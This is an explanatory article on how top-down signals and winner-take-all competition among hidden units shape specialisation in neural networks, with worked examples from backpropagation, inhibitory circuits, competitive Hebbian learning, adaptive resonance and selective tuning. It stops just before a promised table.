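# Top-down modulation and winner-take-all competition among hidden units in deep networks, and how they shape specialisation

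## What do top-down modulation, competition and specialisation mean in a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from simple computing elements, called units, arranged in layers. Numbers enter at the first layer, pass through one or more layers of hidden units, and leave at the output. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. In many trained networks, only a few hidden units respond to a given input or represent a given feature of the data, and the rest contribute little. Researchers describe this as competition, and its extreme form as winner-take-all. A unit has specialised when it represents one feature, class or cluster rather than a mixture. Top-down modulation is any influence that layers nearer the output have on the competition among units in the layers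 below them.

Top-down modulation, competition and specialisation each have more than one meaning, and people who study brains often use a different one from people who train deep networks.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A hidden unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, point out that ReLU amounts to multiplying the sum by a switch that is either 1 or 0, so a ReLU unit is a linear unit with a gate on it. For a network with one hidden layer and a single output, the whole calculation is

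f(x) = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₘhₘ, with hⱼ = max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Here wⱼ holds the weights into unit j, bⱼ is its bias, hⱼ is its response, and aⱼ is its output weight, through which the unit affects what comes next. People call this a two-layer network because it has two sets of weights. Deeper networks repeat the hidden step, with each layer taking the previous layer's responses as input. A unit in these networks has one output weight for every unit it feeds.

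Take three hidden units without biases, the input (2, 1) and a desired output, or target, of 3.

| Unit | Weights in | Sum | Response | Output weight | Contribution | Signal sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | (1, −3) | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The contributions add up to an output of 0, so the residual error, the part of the target that the output does not yet account for, is 3. Training reduces a single number called the loss. For problems like this one, the loss is usually half the squared residual, which here is 4.5.

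The last column holds the backpropagated gradient, which is the residual times the unit's output weight times the slope of ReLU (1 for a unit that is on, 0 for a unit that is off). Under the sign convention used here, a positive value means that a larger response from that unit would lower the loss. Each incoming weight changes by the product of this gradient, the input on that connection and a small learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, A's incoming weights become (1.15, 0.075) and C's become (−0.3, 0.85), while B's don't change. The output weights also change, in proportion to the residual and to each unit's response, so A's rises to 0.8 and C's to −0.85. For the same input, the network now outputs 1.69, which reduces the residual to 1.31 and the loss to 0.86.

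Unit B has the largest output weight of the three but receives no signal, because it was off. A ReLU unit that is off for every input in the data is called a dead unit, and it stops learning because it never receives a signal.

### Three kinds of top-down signal

Neuroscientists usually use "top-down modulation" to mean feedback activity, in which a later layer sends activity back to an earlier one while the network is still processing the input, changing how the earlier units respond. Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, built this into an artificial network modelled on the cortex, where top-down input mostly changes the size of a response without causing one. In their main version, each unit collects its feedback separately, passes it through a nonlinear function, and multiplies its ordinary response by the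 result. In the example above, a feedback factor of 1.5 would raise A's response from 2 to 3 and leave B's at zero. They also tried a mixed version in which feedback slightly lowers the threshold for responding, as some brain recordings suggest it does.

A plasticity gate leaves the response alone and decides which units may change their weights. Rombouts, Bohte and Roelfsema (2015), in *How Attention Can Create Synaptic Tags for the Learning of Working Memories*, give an unusually clean example, a model of trial-and-error learning. Once the network has chosen an action, the output unit for that action sends a signal back that tags the connections responsible for the choice. A second signal, the same everywhere, carries the difference between the reward the network got and the reward it predicted. Each connection then changes by

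learning rate × reward error × tag

so that an untagged connection stays put however large the error is. In this model the feedback has no effect at all on the activity of the hidden units. The cortex may have machinery for something similar. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, describes a circuit in which top-down signals excite one class of inhibitory neuron, which silences another class, which in turn stops suppressing the dendrites of the main excitatory cells. For as long as that lasts, the connections on those dendrites can change.

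The remaining kind, in the last column of the table, is the backpropagated gradient together with the output weights it passes through. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Luck Matters*, use "top-down modulation" in this sense. In their analysis of ReLU networks, the state of the upper layer's weights determines how strongly each unit below is pulled towards a feature. Output weights therefore set both how much a unit matters to the output and how much of the error reaches it. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, separated these two roles by sending the error back through fixed random weights instead. On handwritten digits, their network reached a mean error of 2.1%, against 2.4% for ordinary backpropagation. In their simpler models, too, the teaching signal affects learning but does not alter the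 units' responses.

In a standard feedforward network, activity runs only from input to output. The only top-down signal is the gradient, which is passed back after the loss has been computed. Once training stops, later layers influence earlier ones only through the changes that past gradients made to the weights. Evidence about feedback activity in the visual cortex is therefore of little use, on its own, for explaining how an ordinary image classifier works.

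Gates and gradients differ less sharply from each other than either does from feedback activity. Rombouts and colleagues show that their learning rule performs gradient descent on the squared reward error. The tags in their model grow with the feedback weight and the slope of the unit's nonlinearity, both of which backpropagation also uses. The review *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* places such signals on a scale of precision, from a single number that conveys reward or attention to every neuron to a separate error signal for each neuron.

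### Two kinds of competition

Units can compete to respond to an input, or they can compete to acquire a feature. Both go by the name winner-take-all.

Units compete to respond for as long as the input lasts. In brains, active neurons suppress others in the same layer (lateral inhibition) until only the most strongly driven remain active. Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Competition, stability, and functionality in excitatory-inhibitory neural circuits*, treat such a circuit as a game. Each neuron has an energy that depends on its own activity and that of the other neurons, and the circuit settles at a Nash equilibrium, where no neuron could lower its energy by changing only its own activity.

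This competition is fast. *Mechanisms and functions of respiration-driven gamma oscillations in the primary olfactory cortex*, a study of mice, links the selection of winners to gamma oscillations, rhythms that Etter puts at 30 to 120 cycles per second, so one round takes roughly 8 to 33 milliseconds. Several cells may win the same round. *Dentate Gyrus Circuitry Features Improve Performance of Sparse Approximation Algorithms* describes a rule under which a cell fires if its excitation is within some percentage of the most excited cell's, because it then reaches its threshold before the inhibition arrives. The artificial counterpart, k-winners-take-all, takes a single forward pass and keeps the k largest responses in a layer while setting the others to zero. The competition restarts with each input, so a unit that lost on one input may win on the next.

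Hidden units compete to acquire features throughout training, and the outcome tends to persist. Tian and colleagues describe a network learning to copy the outputs of a second, fixed network, with its hidden units competing to match the fixed network's units. Hidden units that happen to start close to one of these targets converge on it fastest. For two-layer networks, they prove that the output weights of irrelevant hidden units shrink to zero, assuming limited overlap between the targets. Saxe and colleagues describe a "neural race" between pathways through the network. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies the smallest version, a network with two hidden units and no nonlinearity. If the faster pathway finishes learning before the slower one has properly begun, the faster one learns the whole task and the slower one stays unused.

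The residual error connects the competing units. As one unit supplies the missing output, the residual shrinks, and the signal to the others tends to shrink with it. In the example above, a single training step cut the signal to A from 1.5 to 1.05 and the signal to C from −3 to about −1.1. The units don't suppress one another's responses, so two can respond at full strength to the same input while only one still receives a large error signal. "Competition" is therefore a looser term here than it is in the cortex.

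Either kind of competition can occur without the other. An ordinary ReLU network has no built-in lateral inhibition, so if its units compete, they compete for features. In a layer with frozen weights and a k-winners rule, units compete to be active on each input, but none of them learns a feature. Both kinds occur together when only the winners can learn, as happens under many rules based on Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together.

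### Measuring specialisation

After training, we can check whether a unit has specialised by looking at which feature its weights line up with. We can also show the network many inputs and measure how exclusively the unit responds to one group of them.

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, use both. Their data fall into clusters. Each cluster c has a centre μ and a direction v along which the target varies, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The alignment score of a unit with weights w is

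S = √((w·μ)² + (w·v)²) / ‖w‖

for whichever cluster gives the largest value. It equals 1 when the weights lie entirely in the plane of μ and v, and they count a unit as aligned from 0.9 upwards. The exclusivity score M is the unit's mean squared response to inputs from that cluster, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all clusters. A unit that responds equally to K clusters scores 1/K.

A toy example shows how the two scores can give different results. Suppose the red cluster contains only the input (1, 0) and the blue cluster contains only (0, 1). Alignment with red is the size of the first weight divided by the length of the weight vector. The threshold for both scores is 0.9.

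| Unit | Weights | Bias | Response to red | Response to blue | Alignment with red | Exclusivity to red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Q | (1, 0) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| R | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| S | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

P passes both tests and S fails both. Q has the same weights as P, but its large bias keeps it active for every input. R responds only to red, partly because of a negative weight on the blue coordinate, which also makes it poorly aligned.

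The discrepancy also appears outside toy examples. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained networks with 4,096 hidden units on 25 clusters, without giving the network cluster labels. With GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, 77.7% of the active units were aligned with one cluster, but only 45.7% of those were exclusive to it, meaning that they drew more than half of their squared response from it. With ReLU, only 15.7% of the active units were aligned, and 65.7% of those were exclusive. One likely reason many aligned units fail the exclusivity test is that the coordinate that predicts the target in one cluster varies just as much in the other 24, so inputs from any cluster can activate a unit with a large weight on it. In a second experiment, with 50 clusters and a different geometry, 99.5% of the aligned ReLU units were exclusive. They scored exclusivity only for units that were already aligned,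 so their counts leave out units like R. Their theorem about training covers only alignment.

Other groups define specialisation differently. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) measures it only from the hidden units' responses, using an entropy-based score for how group-specific the units are and a cruder score called purity. Jarvis and colleagues use a stricter definition that applies to the whole layer, in which one unit should account for a feature while the others stay inactive. If a layer contained two identical copies of P, each would pass both tests in the table, but the layer would fail this one. Anyone comparing results on specialisation has to check which definition each paper uses.

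If a few units can represent a feature, the rest are free to represent something else. A standard remedy for forgetting penalises changes to the weights that mattered for an earlier task. Jarvis and colleagues found that this remedy depends on having such spare units, and that without specialisation it either blocked new learning or failed to preserve the old task. Specialised units are also the easiest to interpret, since a unit that responds to one thing can be labelled, but it is less certain that the labelled units are the ones that matter. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Morcos and colleagues, who removed units from trained networks and found that a unit's selectivity for a class did not predict how much it contributed to generalisation.

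## How does a layer pick a few winners, and why do the winners specialise?

Inhibition among a layer's own units is enough to pick winners, without any signal from the layers above. If only the winners learn, they usually specialise too.

### Many competitors and one inhibitory neuron

Betteti and colleagues analyse a circuit in which several excitatory neurons drive a single inhibitory neuron, which suppresses them all equally. The excitatory neurons have no connections to one another. Each neuron's activity x stays between 0 and 1 and follows

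dxⱼ/dt = −xⱼ + clip(w_EE·xⱼ − w_EI·x_I + uⱼ)

dx_I/dt = −x_I + clip(w_IE·(x₁ + … + x_k) − w_II·x_I)

where clip replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. Neuron j receives the input uⱼ from outside the circuit. The four weights are self-excitation (w_EE), the inhibition that reaches each excitatory neuron (w_EI), the drive onto the inhibitory neuron (w_IE) and that neuron's self-inhibition (w_II).

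This circuit is winner-take-all if its weights meet two conditions and its inputs are far enough apart. Self-excitation must be below 1, which guarantees that a given input always leads to the same final activity, whatever the circuit was doing before. The weight w_IE must be at least 1 + w_II, so that one fully active neuron can push the inhibitory neuron to its maximum. With zero midway between the two largest inputs, the winner's input must be at least δ and all the others at most −δ, where δ = 1 − w_EE + w_EI.

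Suppose three excitatory neurons, A, B and C, receive inputs of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, with w_EE = 0.8, w_EI = 0.5, w_IE = 1.5 and w_II = 0.2. All three activities start at zero and begin to rise, A's fastest. The inhibitory neuron rises with them, and once it reaches 1 it subtracts 0.5 from each excitatory neuron's total input. A's total is still 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.1, which clips to 1, so A stays fully active. B's total is −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1 and C's is −0.4, so both fall silent.

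The circuit picks a winner even though these inputs aren't centred on zero. Raising B's input while leaving the other two unchanged shows what centring is for.

| Input to B | Final activity of A | of B | of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same weights can give one winner, a graded response or two winners, depending on the inputs. Inhibition at its maximum acts as a threshold that every neuron's input has to exceed. With these weights, a neuron is silent if its input is below 0.5 (w_EI), fully active above 0.7 (δ) and graded in between. The graded range is 1 − w_EE wide, so stronger self-excitation makes the choice sharper. But if all three inputs were above 0.7, all three neurons would win. Betteti and colleagues deal with this by letting the inhibitory neuron's bias follow the average input.

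They also stack such circuits, each passing its excitatory activity up to the next. While activity is in the graded range, each layer multiplies the difference between two inputs by w_EE/(1 − w_EE), which is 4 when w_EE is 0.8. In their simulation, four layers turned inputs only 0.005 apart into a single winner. However, their stability proof for stacks assumes w_EE is below 0.5, where this factor is less than 1 and each layer shrinks the difference.

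If self-excitation exceeds 1, the outcome can depend on the initial activity. With one excitatory and one inhibitory neuron, activity can oscillate indefinitely once w_EE exceeds 2 + w_II.

Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Invariance of Competition Outcomes in Hypergraph Competitive Dynamics*, find a simpler rule in a different model, borrowed from the ecology of competing species. The outcome depends on k, the strength of the inhibition a unit receives from others relative to the inhibition it applies to itself. If k is below 1, several units can stay active. If k is exactly 1, the unit with the largest input wins from any positive starting point, unless another unit ties with it. If k is above 1, only one unit stays active, and it need not be the one with the largest input.

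Their stability condition explains why. A lone winner stays the only active unit if every rival's total input is less than k times its own. Suppose two units have total inputs of 2 and 1.6. With k = 1.5, either unit can silence the other, even the weaker one, because 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4, which is more than 2. The unit with a head start therefore wins. With k = 0.5, neither can silence the other, and both stay active. Stronger mutual inhibition therefore makes a single winner more likely, but that winner may not be the unit with the largest input. Zhao and colleagues found that letting units inhibit one another in groups of three or more changed the speed of settling and the final activities, but not the kind of outcome.

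### The shortcuts used in machine learning

Simulating a circuit until it settles takes many steps for every input, so machine learning usually computes an approximate outcome directly. The crudest method is k-winners-take-all, known as argmax when there is only one winner. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* uses a method closer to the circuit, subtracting from each unit β times the mean activity of all the other hidden units. This requires no learned inhibitory weights.

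Softmax is the usual soft version. It turns inputs u into outputs y that add up to 1:

yⱼ = exp(uⱼ/τ) / (exp(u₁/τ) + … + exp(u_k/τ))

The temperature τ sets how soft the competition is. As τ approaches zero, softmax becomes argmax, and as τ grows, the outputs become equal. Classifiers also commonly end in softmax, which turns their outputs into class probabilities, as Ororbia explains in *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2023).

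| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Argmax | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Two winners | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Subtract the mean of the others (β = 1) | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Adding the same amount to every input leaves the softmax outputs unchanged, so centring the inputs is unnecessary. Their scale does matter, because multiplying them all by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. Softmax also never reduces a unit's output to exactly zero, which matters once the outputs control learning.

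*Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (Loverich, 2026) uses a k-winners rule that ranks responses by absolute size, so a strongly negative response can win. With two winners, for example, (−3, 0.2, 2, −0.1) becomes (−3, 0, 2, 0). In this design, each unit belongs to a class and competes only with other units of the same class.

### Why winning leads to specialising

The basic Hebbian rule changes a weight by η × y × x, where x is the input on the connection, y is the unit's response and η is the learning rate. Left alone, the rule is unstable, because larger weights produce larger responses, which produce larger changes. Oja's rule from 1982, which *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (2026) uses as a starting point, adds a term that shrinks the weights of active units:

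Δw = η·y·(x − y·w)

A unit trained this way finds the direction along which the inputs vary most. Without competition, every unit in the layer can find that same direction, so a hundred units can all learn the same feature.

Competitive learning solves this by letting only the winner learn. Christoph von der Malsburg used the idea in 1973 to model how cells in the visual cortex become selective for edges at particular angles, and Stephen Grossberg developed the theory over the following years. David Rumelhart and David Zipser gave it its best-known treatment in *Feature Discovery by Competitive Learning* (1985). In its simplest form, the unit whose weights are closest to the input wins, and its weights move part of the way towards that input:

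w ← w + η(x − w)

When all the weight vectors have the same length, the unit whose weight vector is closest to the input also has the largest weighted sum, so any of the competitions above can select it.

Units A, B and C start with the weights (0.80, 0.60), (0.40, 0.92) and (0.10, 0.99). For the input (1, 0), their weighted sums are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, as before. The units receive three inputs in turn, called east (1, 0), north-east (0.7, 0.7) and north (0, 1), with η = 0.5. The middle columns give each unit's squared distance from the input.

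| Step | Input | A | B | C | Winner and its new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | East | 0.40 | 1.21 | 1.79 | A (0.90, 0.30) |
| 2 | North-east | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.44 | B (0.55, 0.81) |
| 3 | North | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0.01 | C (0.05, 1.00) |
| 4 | East | 0.10 | 0.86 | 1.89 | A (0.95, 0.15) |
| 5 | North-east | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.51 | B (0.63, 0.76) |
| 6 | North | 1.63 | 0.45 | 0.00 | C (0.03, 1.00) |

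Initially, A was the closest unit to both east and north-east. Learning about east moved A away from north-east, which let B win north-east. From then on, each win halves the winner's distance from its input and makes the next win more certain. The units divide up the inputs without being assigned them, because a unit that moves towards one input usually moves away from others, and losing units stay where they are until an input arrives that they are closest to.

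When there are more inputs than units and the learning rate is small, each unit's weights settle near the average of the inputs it wins. This makes competitive learning an online version of k-means, a standard method for clustering data. Rumelhart and Zipser trained two competing units on pairs of neighbouring points from a four-by-four grid. The units came to respond to adjoining halves of the grid, although nothing in the input described the grid's layout.

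### Units that never win

Losing units stay where they are, some of them permanently. Suppose B starts at (0.2, 0.4) instead, with everything else the same. A now wins both east and north-east and moves back and forth between them. In the long run, when north-east appears, A's squared distance from it is about 0.26, while B's is 0.34. B is always slightly too far away to win, so it never moves. It is a dead unit, and A has to represent both inputs.

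Dead units are the standard failure of competitive learning. Rumelhart and Zipser suggested letting the losers learn too, at a much lower rate, so that they drift towards the data until they start to win. They also suggested making units more sensitive the less often they win.

Duane DeSieno turned the same idea into a formula in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning* (1988). Each unit keeps a running average p of how often it wins. With N units, the winner is the one with the smallest value of

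squared distance − γ(1/N − p)

so a unit that wins less than its fair share gets a bonus, and one that wins too often gets a penalty. In the example, A wins two-thirds of the time, C one-third and B never. With γ = 0.2, the values for north-east are about 0.32 for A and 0.27 for B. B wins and moves to (0.45, 0.55), and the next time north-east appears it is the closest unit without any help.

Brains may achieve something similar with adaptive thresholds. In 2015, Peter Diehl and Matthew Cook built a network of spiking neurons in which a neuron's threshold rises each time it spikes and then slowly falls, so no neuron can dominate for long. Large networks that send each input to a few groups of units use balancing losses for the same purpose.

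These cures push units to win equally often, which works well only if the clusters are equally common. If one cluster supplies 80% of the inputs, a strong conscience spreads most of the units over that cluster and leaves few for the rest.

### Pushing the runner-up away

Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, asked whether a competitive layer could learn features as useful as those from backpropagation. Their rule adds a push on units that come close to winning to ordinary competitive learning.

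An input v first gives each hidden unit a current I, which is roughly its weighted sum. The units then inhibit one another until their activities h settle:

τ dhⱼ/dt = Iⱼ − w_inh × (sum of the other units' positive activities) − hⱼ

For currents of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 and an inhibition strength w_inh of 0.4, the activities settle at 0.76 for A, 0.10 for B and −0.24 for C. Krotov and Hopfield then compare each activity with a threshold. Units above the threshold move their weights towards the input, units between zero and the threshold move theirs away from it, and units below zero don't learn. With a threshold of 0.5, A's weights move towards the input, B's move away and C's don't change. The weight change also includes a term like the one in Oja's rule, which brings each unit's weight vector to a fixed length.

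Waiting for the activities to settle is slow, so in practice they ranked the currents instead. The top unit learns at full strength. The runner-up, or another unit at a chosen rank, learns with a strength of −Δ, which pushes it away from the input. The other units don't learn. With the starting weights from the earlier table, the input (1, 0), a learning rate of 0.1 and Δ = 0.4, one step of the simplest version raises A's current from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowers B's from 0.40 to 0.37. The push keeps a second unit from learning the same pattern. It also produces negative weights, even though the inputs are never negative, so a unit can encode where ink is missing as well as where it is present.

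After training 2,000 hidden units without labels, Krotov and Hopfield froze them and trained an output layer with labels. The network misclassified 1.52% of test images on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A network of the same size trained entirely by backpropagation misclassified about 1.5%. On CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten categories, the first network misclassified 49.25% and the backpropagation network 44.74%.

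The MNIST result was surprising in 2018 because the hidden layer had learned without labels. But MNIST is an easy test, and the two CIFAR-10 networks used different activation functions. The competitive one raised its hidden responses to the tenth power before the output layer, while the backpropagation one used ordinary ReLU. The error on MNIST also depended on this exponent and was lowest at about 4.5. The learned features seem to need an output stage that exaggerates the differences between strong and weak responses.

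### From one layer to several

For years, stacking competitive layers brought little or no gain. The most successful attempt to change this is SoftHebb, which replaces the hard choice of a winner with softmax. Moraitis and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, supplied the theory. They treat each unit as one possible hidden cause of the input and its softmax output as the probability of that cause. They then show that a Hebbian-like rule improves the fit between this model and the data. The rule is

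Δw = η·y·(x − u·w)

where u is the unit's weighted sum and y is its softmax output. *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) relates it to a rule of Grossberg's called the instar rule, and the resemblance to w + η(x − w) is easy to see. Every unit learns a little, in proportion to its share of the softmax, and the factor u brings the weights to length 1.

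In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (2022), Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues made the method work in several layers. They reversed the sign of the update for every unit except the strongest, a softer version of Krotov and Hopfield's push. They used convolutional layers, in which each unit receives input from a small patch and the same weights apply across the whole image, and gave each layer four times as many units as the one before. They trained the layers one at a time, with a single pass through the data, then trained a linear classifier with labels. The table gives their test accuracies on CIFAR-10.

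| Hidden layers | SoftHebb | Backpropagation, same network |
|---|---|---|
| One fully connected layer | 43.9% | 55.7% |
| One convolutional layer | 71.1% | 72.4% |
| Three convolutional layers | 80.3% | 84.0% |

Much of the improvement comes from the architecture. In a fully connected layer of the same size, SoftHebb was less accurate than Krotov and Hopfield's rule, which reached about 51%, and adding a second fully connected layer lowered SoftHebb's accuracy to 32.9%. A single convolutional layer with random, untrained weights reached 63.9%. Training that layer with hard winner-take-all learning gave a slightly lower accuracy of 62.7%. Learning with soft competition did better than both, at 71.1%, and was most accurate at a temperature of around 1.

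On STL-10, which has few labelled images, SoftHebb reached 76.2% accuracy against 74.5% for backpropagation, since SoftHebb could also learn from the unlabelled images. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, SoftHebb reached only 27.3%, compared with 14.0% for random weights and 76.5% for a large network trained by backpropagation without labels.

In January 2025, *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* still treated SoftHebb's 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the Hebbian record. Loverich's November 2026 method uses no gradients, but it uses labels throughout. It in effect adds a plasticity gate to the competition. Unless the network already classifies an image correctly by a clear margin, the units assigned to the correct class move their weights towards their inputs, and those assigned to the highest-scoring wrong class move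 theirs away.

Competition may not be the best way to make Hebbian units differ. In *Rethinking Hebbian Principle*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace it with a penalty on overlap between the units' responses across a batch of images. This forces the units to carry different information, but doesn't force any of them to represent a single cluster. They report the best results of any unsupervised method based on synaptic plasticity on CIFAR-10 and two harder image collections. However, their method backpropagates an error through a small auxiliary network attached to each block, so it is less local than SoftHebb.

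### Frequent features and useful ones

A competitive layer learns whatever reduces the distance between its weights and its inputs, which may have nothing to do with the task. Suppose each input has two coordinates, overall brightness, which is 3 or −3, and a small mark, which is 0.5 or −0.5. All four combinations are equally common, and the label depends only on the mark. If two units split the inputs by brightness, the squared distance from each input to its unit's weights is 0.25. If they split the inputs by the mark, the squared distance is 9. Competitive learning therefore favours brightness, and both units are useless for predicting the label.

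SoftHebb works as well as it does because the common patterns in natural images are often useful ones. But the results table in Journé and colleagues also includes a k-means system that reached 74.1% on STL-10, only about two points below SoftHebb, so plain clustering can achieve most of what SoftHebb does on that dataset.

Rumelhart and Zipser had already run into the problem in 1985, when they wanted two units to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones on a six-by-six grid. Two different horizontal lines share no points, but every horizontal line crosses every vertical one, so grouping the lines by overlap cannot separate them by orientation. Rumelhart and Zipser had to add another layer and, during training, extra inputs that signalled which kind of line was present.

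## How can feedback activity from a later layer decide which units win?

Without feedback, the units with the strongest input from below tend to win. Feedback activity from a later layer can change which units win while the network is still processing the input. Even fairly weak feedback can do this, because competition amplifies small differences between units.

Suppose two units have responses of 1.0 and 0.9, and feedback from a later layer multiplies the second by 1.2, raising it to 1.08. The second unit still responds to the same feature, but more strongly, which is called gain modulation. The effect on the rest of the network depends on whether the units compete.

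| Competition | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 and 0.90 | 1.00 and 1.08 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.31 and 0.69 |
| Winner-take-all | 1.00 and 0 | 0 and 1.08 |

Without competition, the feedback leaves both units active and raises the total input to a later unit that sums their responses by only 4%, from 1.90 to 1.98. With winner-take-all competition, the same feedback silences one unit and turns on the other.

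Any factor above 1.11 would have reversed this outcome, but a factor of 1.2 would not have made a unit that started at 0.8 win. Multiplication also can't activate a silent unit, but feedback that adds to the unit's input can. Van der Himst (2022), in *Bayesian Integration of Information Using Top-Down Modulated WTA Networks*, added feedback to the input of spiking neurons before lateral inhibition picked a winner. A neuron's chance of firing in this model grows exponentially with its accumulated input, so an extra 0.18 of input multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.2. The feedback improved the network's inferences and its learning.

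*Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a review of feedback in vision, points out that one pass down and one pass up are enough if feedback only strengthens or weakens certain features. Other designs repeat the loop, so that a provisional winner affects the units that drive it.

### Testing the winner

In Stephen Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory, feedback tests a winner that competition has already picked. The model has a layer of feature units, a layer of category units and a separate alarm called the orienting system. *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2* describes a cycle in which the input activates feature units, these drive the category units, and the category units compete until one wins. The winner then sends its learned pattern of features back to the feature layer. Features that match the pattern stay active, and the feedback suppresses the others.

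The input excites the alarm, and the surviving features inhibit it. A parameter called vigilance sets how strongly the input excites the alarm. If too few features survive, the alarm goes off and silences the winning category, and the competition runs again without that category.

Suppose an input has five active features, numbered 1 to 5, and vigilance is set to 0.7. In a simple version of the model, the category with the largest share of its expected features present in the input wins first.

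| | Category P | Category Q |
|---|---|---|
| Expected features | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| Share present in the input | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Features that survive feedback | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Excitation of the alarm (0.7 × 5) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Inhibition of the alarm | 3 | 4 |
| Outcome | Reset | Accepted |

P wins the first round because the input contains every feature in its template, but it fails the vigilance test because the template covers too little of the input. Q wins the second round and passes. The matching features and the category then keep each other active, which is the "resonance" in the theory's name, and learning begins only then. With a vigilance of 0.5, P would have passed in the first round.

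*Neural Dynamics of Autistic Repetitive Behaviors and Fragile X Syndrome* describes feedback that modulates expected features and suppresses the features around them. An expectation can therefore prepare a feature unit to respond, but the unit still needs input from below to become fully active.

### Pruning from the top down

John Tsotsos's selective tuning model also starts with a winner in the top layer, but uses feedback to find the parts of the input responsible for it. Rothenstein and Tsotsos (2014), in *Attentional Modulation and Selection*, point out that most models of attention don't explain where the attention signal comes from or how its targets are selected. In selective tuning, the competition produces the signal.

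The input first passes up through all the layers, and then the top units compete. One unit inhibits another only if its response is larger by more than a margin θ, so several units with similar responses can win together. Each winner then starts a competition among its direct inputs, weighted by how much each contributes to it. Inhibition cuts off the losing inputs, and the winning inputs start competitions among their own inputs. This repeats down to the first layer.

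For example, suppose θ is 0.1 and the two top units have responses of 1.15 and 0.90. The first unit wins. Its three inputs contribute 0.80, 0.75 and −0.40, the last from a distracting object. The first two inputs differ by less than θ, so both survive, while inhibition removes the third. This raises the winner's response to 1.55, even though the feedback only inhibits. The losing top unit keeps its response, so the rest of the scene is still represented.

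Rothenstein and Tsotsos simulated a neuron that received input from two objects but preferred only one. The other object lowered its response. Once selection began, 100 milliseconds after the objects appeared, the response rebounded strongly. Halving the unwanted input instead of removing it brought the response closer to its level for the preferred object alone. In a four-layer version, attention affected the top layer first and the bottom layer last, as in recordings from monkeys.

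*STNet* (Biparva and Tsotsos, 2017) applied the method to three standard image classifiers. At each layer, the algorithm adds up the negative contributions to a winning unit, then adds the positive ones from the largest down until the total is above zero. With contributions of 3, 2, 1.5, 1 and −4, it keeps only the 3 and the 2. In convolutional layers, it then narrows these to the connected patch with the best combination of strength and size. Finally, it scales the remaining contributions to add up to 1 and passes the signal down in those proportions.

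The task was to draw a box around the main object in a photograph. With the AlexNet classifier, selective tuning drew the wrong box for 40.3% of images, against 49.6% for an earlier feedback method. With the other two classifiers, it beat the best earlier method by only 0.1 percentage points. Biparva and Tsotsos gave the top layer the correct label, so the results measure how well feedback locates a known object, not whether it helps to recognise one.

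### Suppressing units that explain nothing new

Sparse coding represents an input as a sum of a few stored patterns, with one unit for each pattern. Units inhibit one another in proportion to how much their patterns overlap, so two units rarely represent the same part of the input. In a hierarchy, later layers can also influence which units win. *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust* (2018) gives the example of an image that activates both dog-like and cat-like features. An active "dog" unit in a later layer reinforces the dog-like features and inhibits the cat-like ones.

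Kim, Hannan and Kenyon (2017), in *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons*, give each unit an internal state u that changes according to

du/dt = −u + match with the input − overlap with active rivals − (u − reconstruction from above)

The last term pulls each unit towards the value that the layer above would reconstruct for it. A small network was trained on handwritten and printed versions of "B" and "13". It was then shown an ambiguous handwritten character, first alone and then with a printed "13". The table gives the distance from the network's code for the character to its typical codes for "B" and "13", so the smaller number in each pair is the better match.

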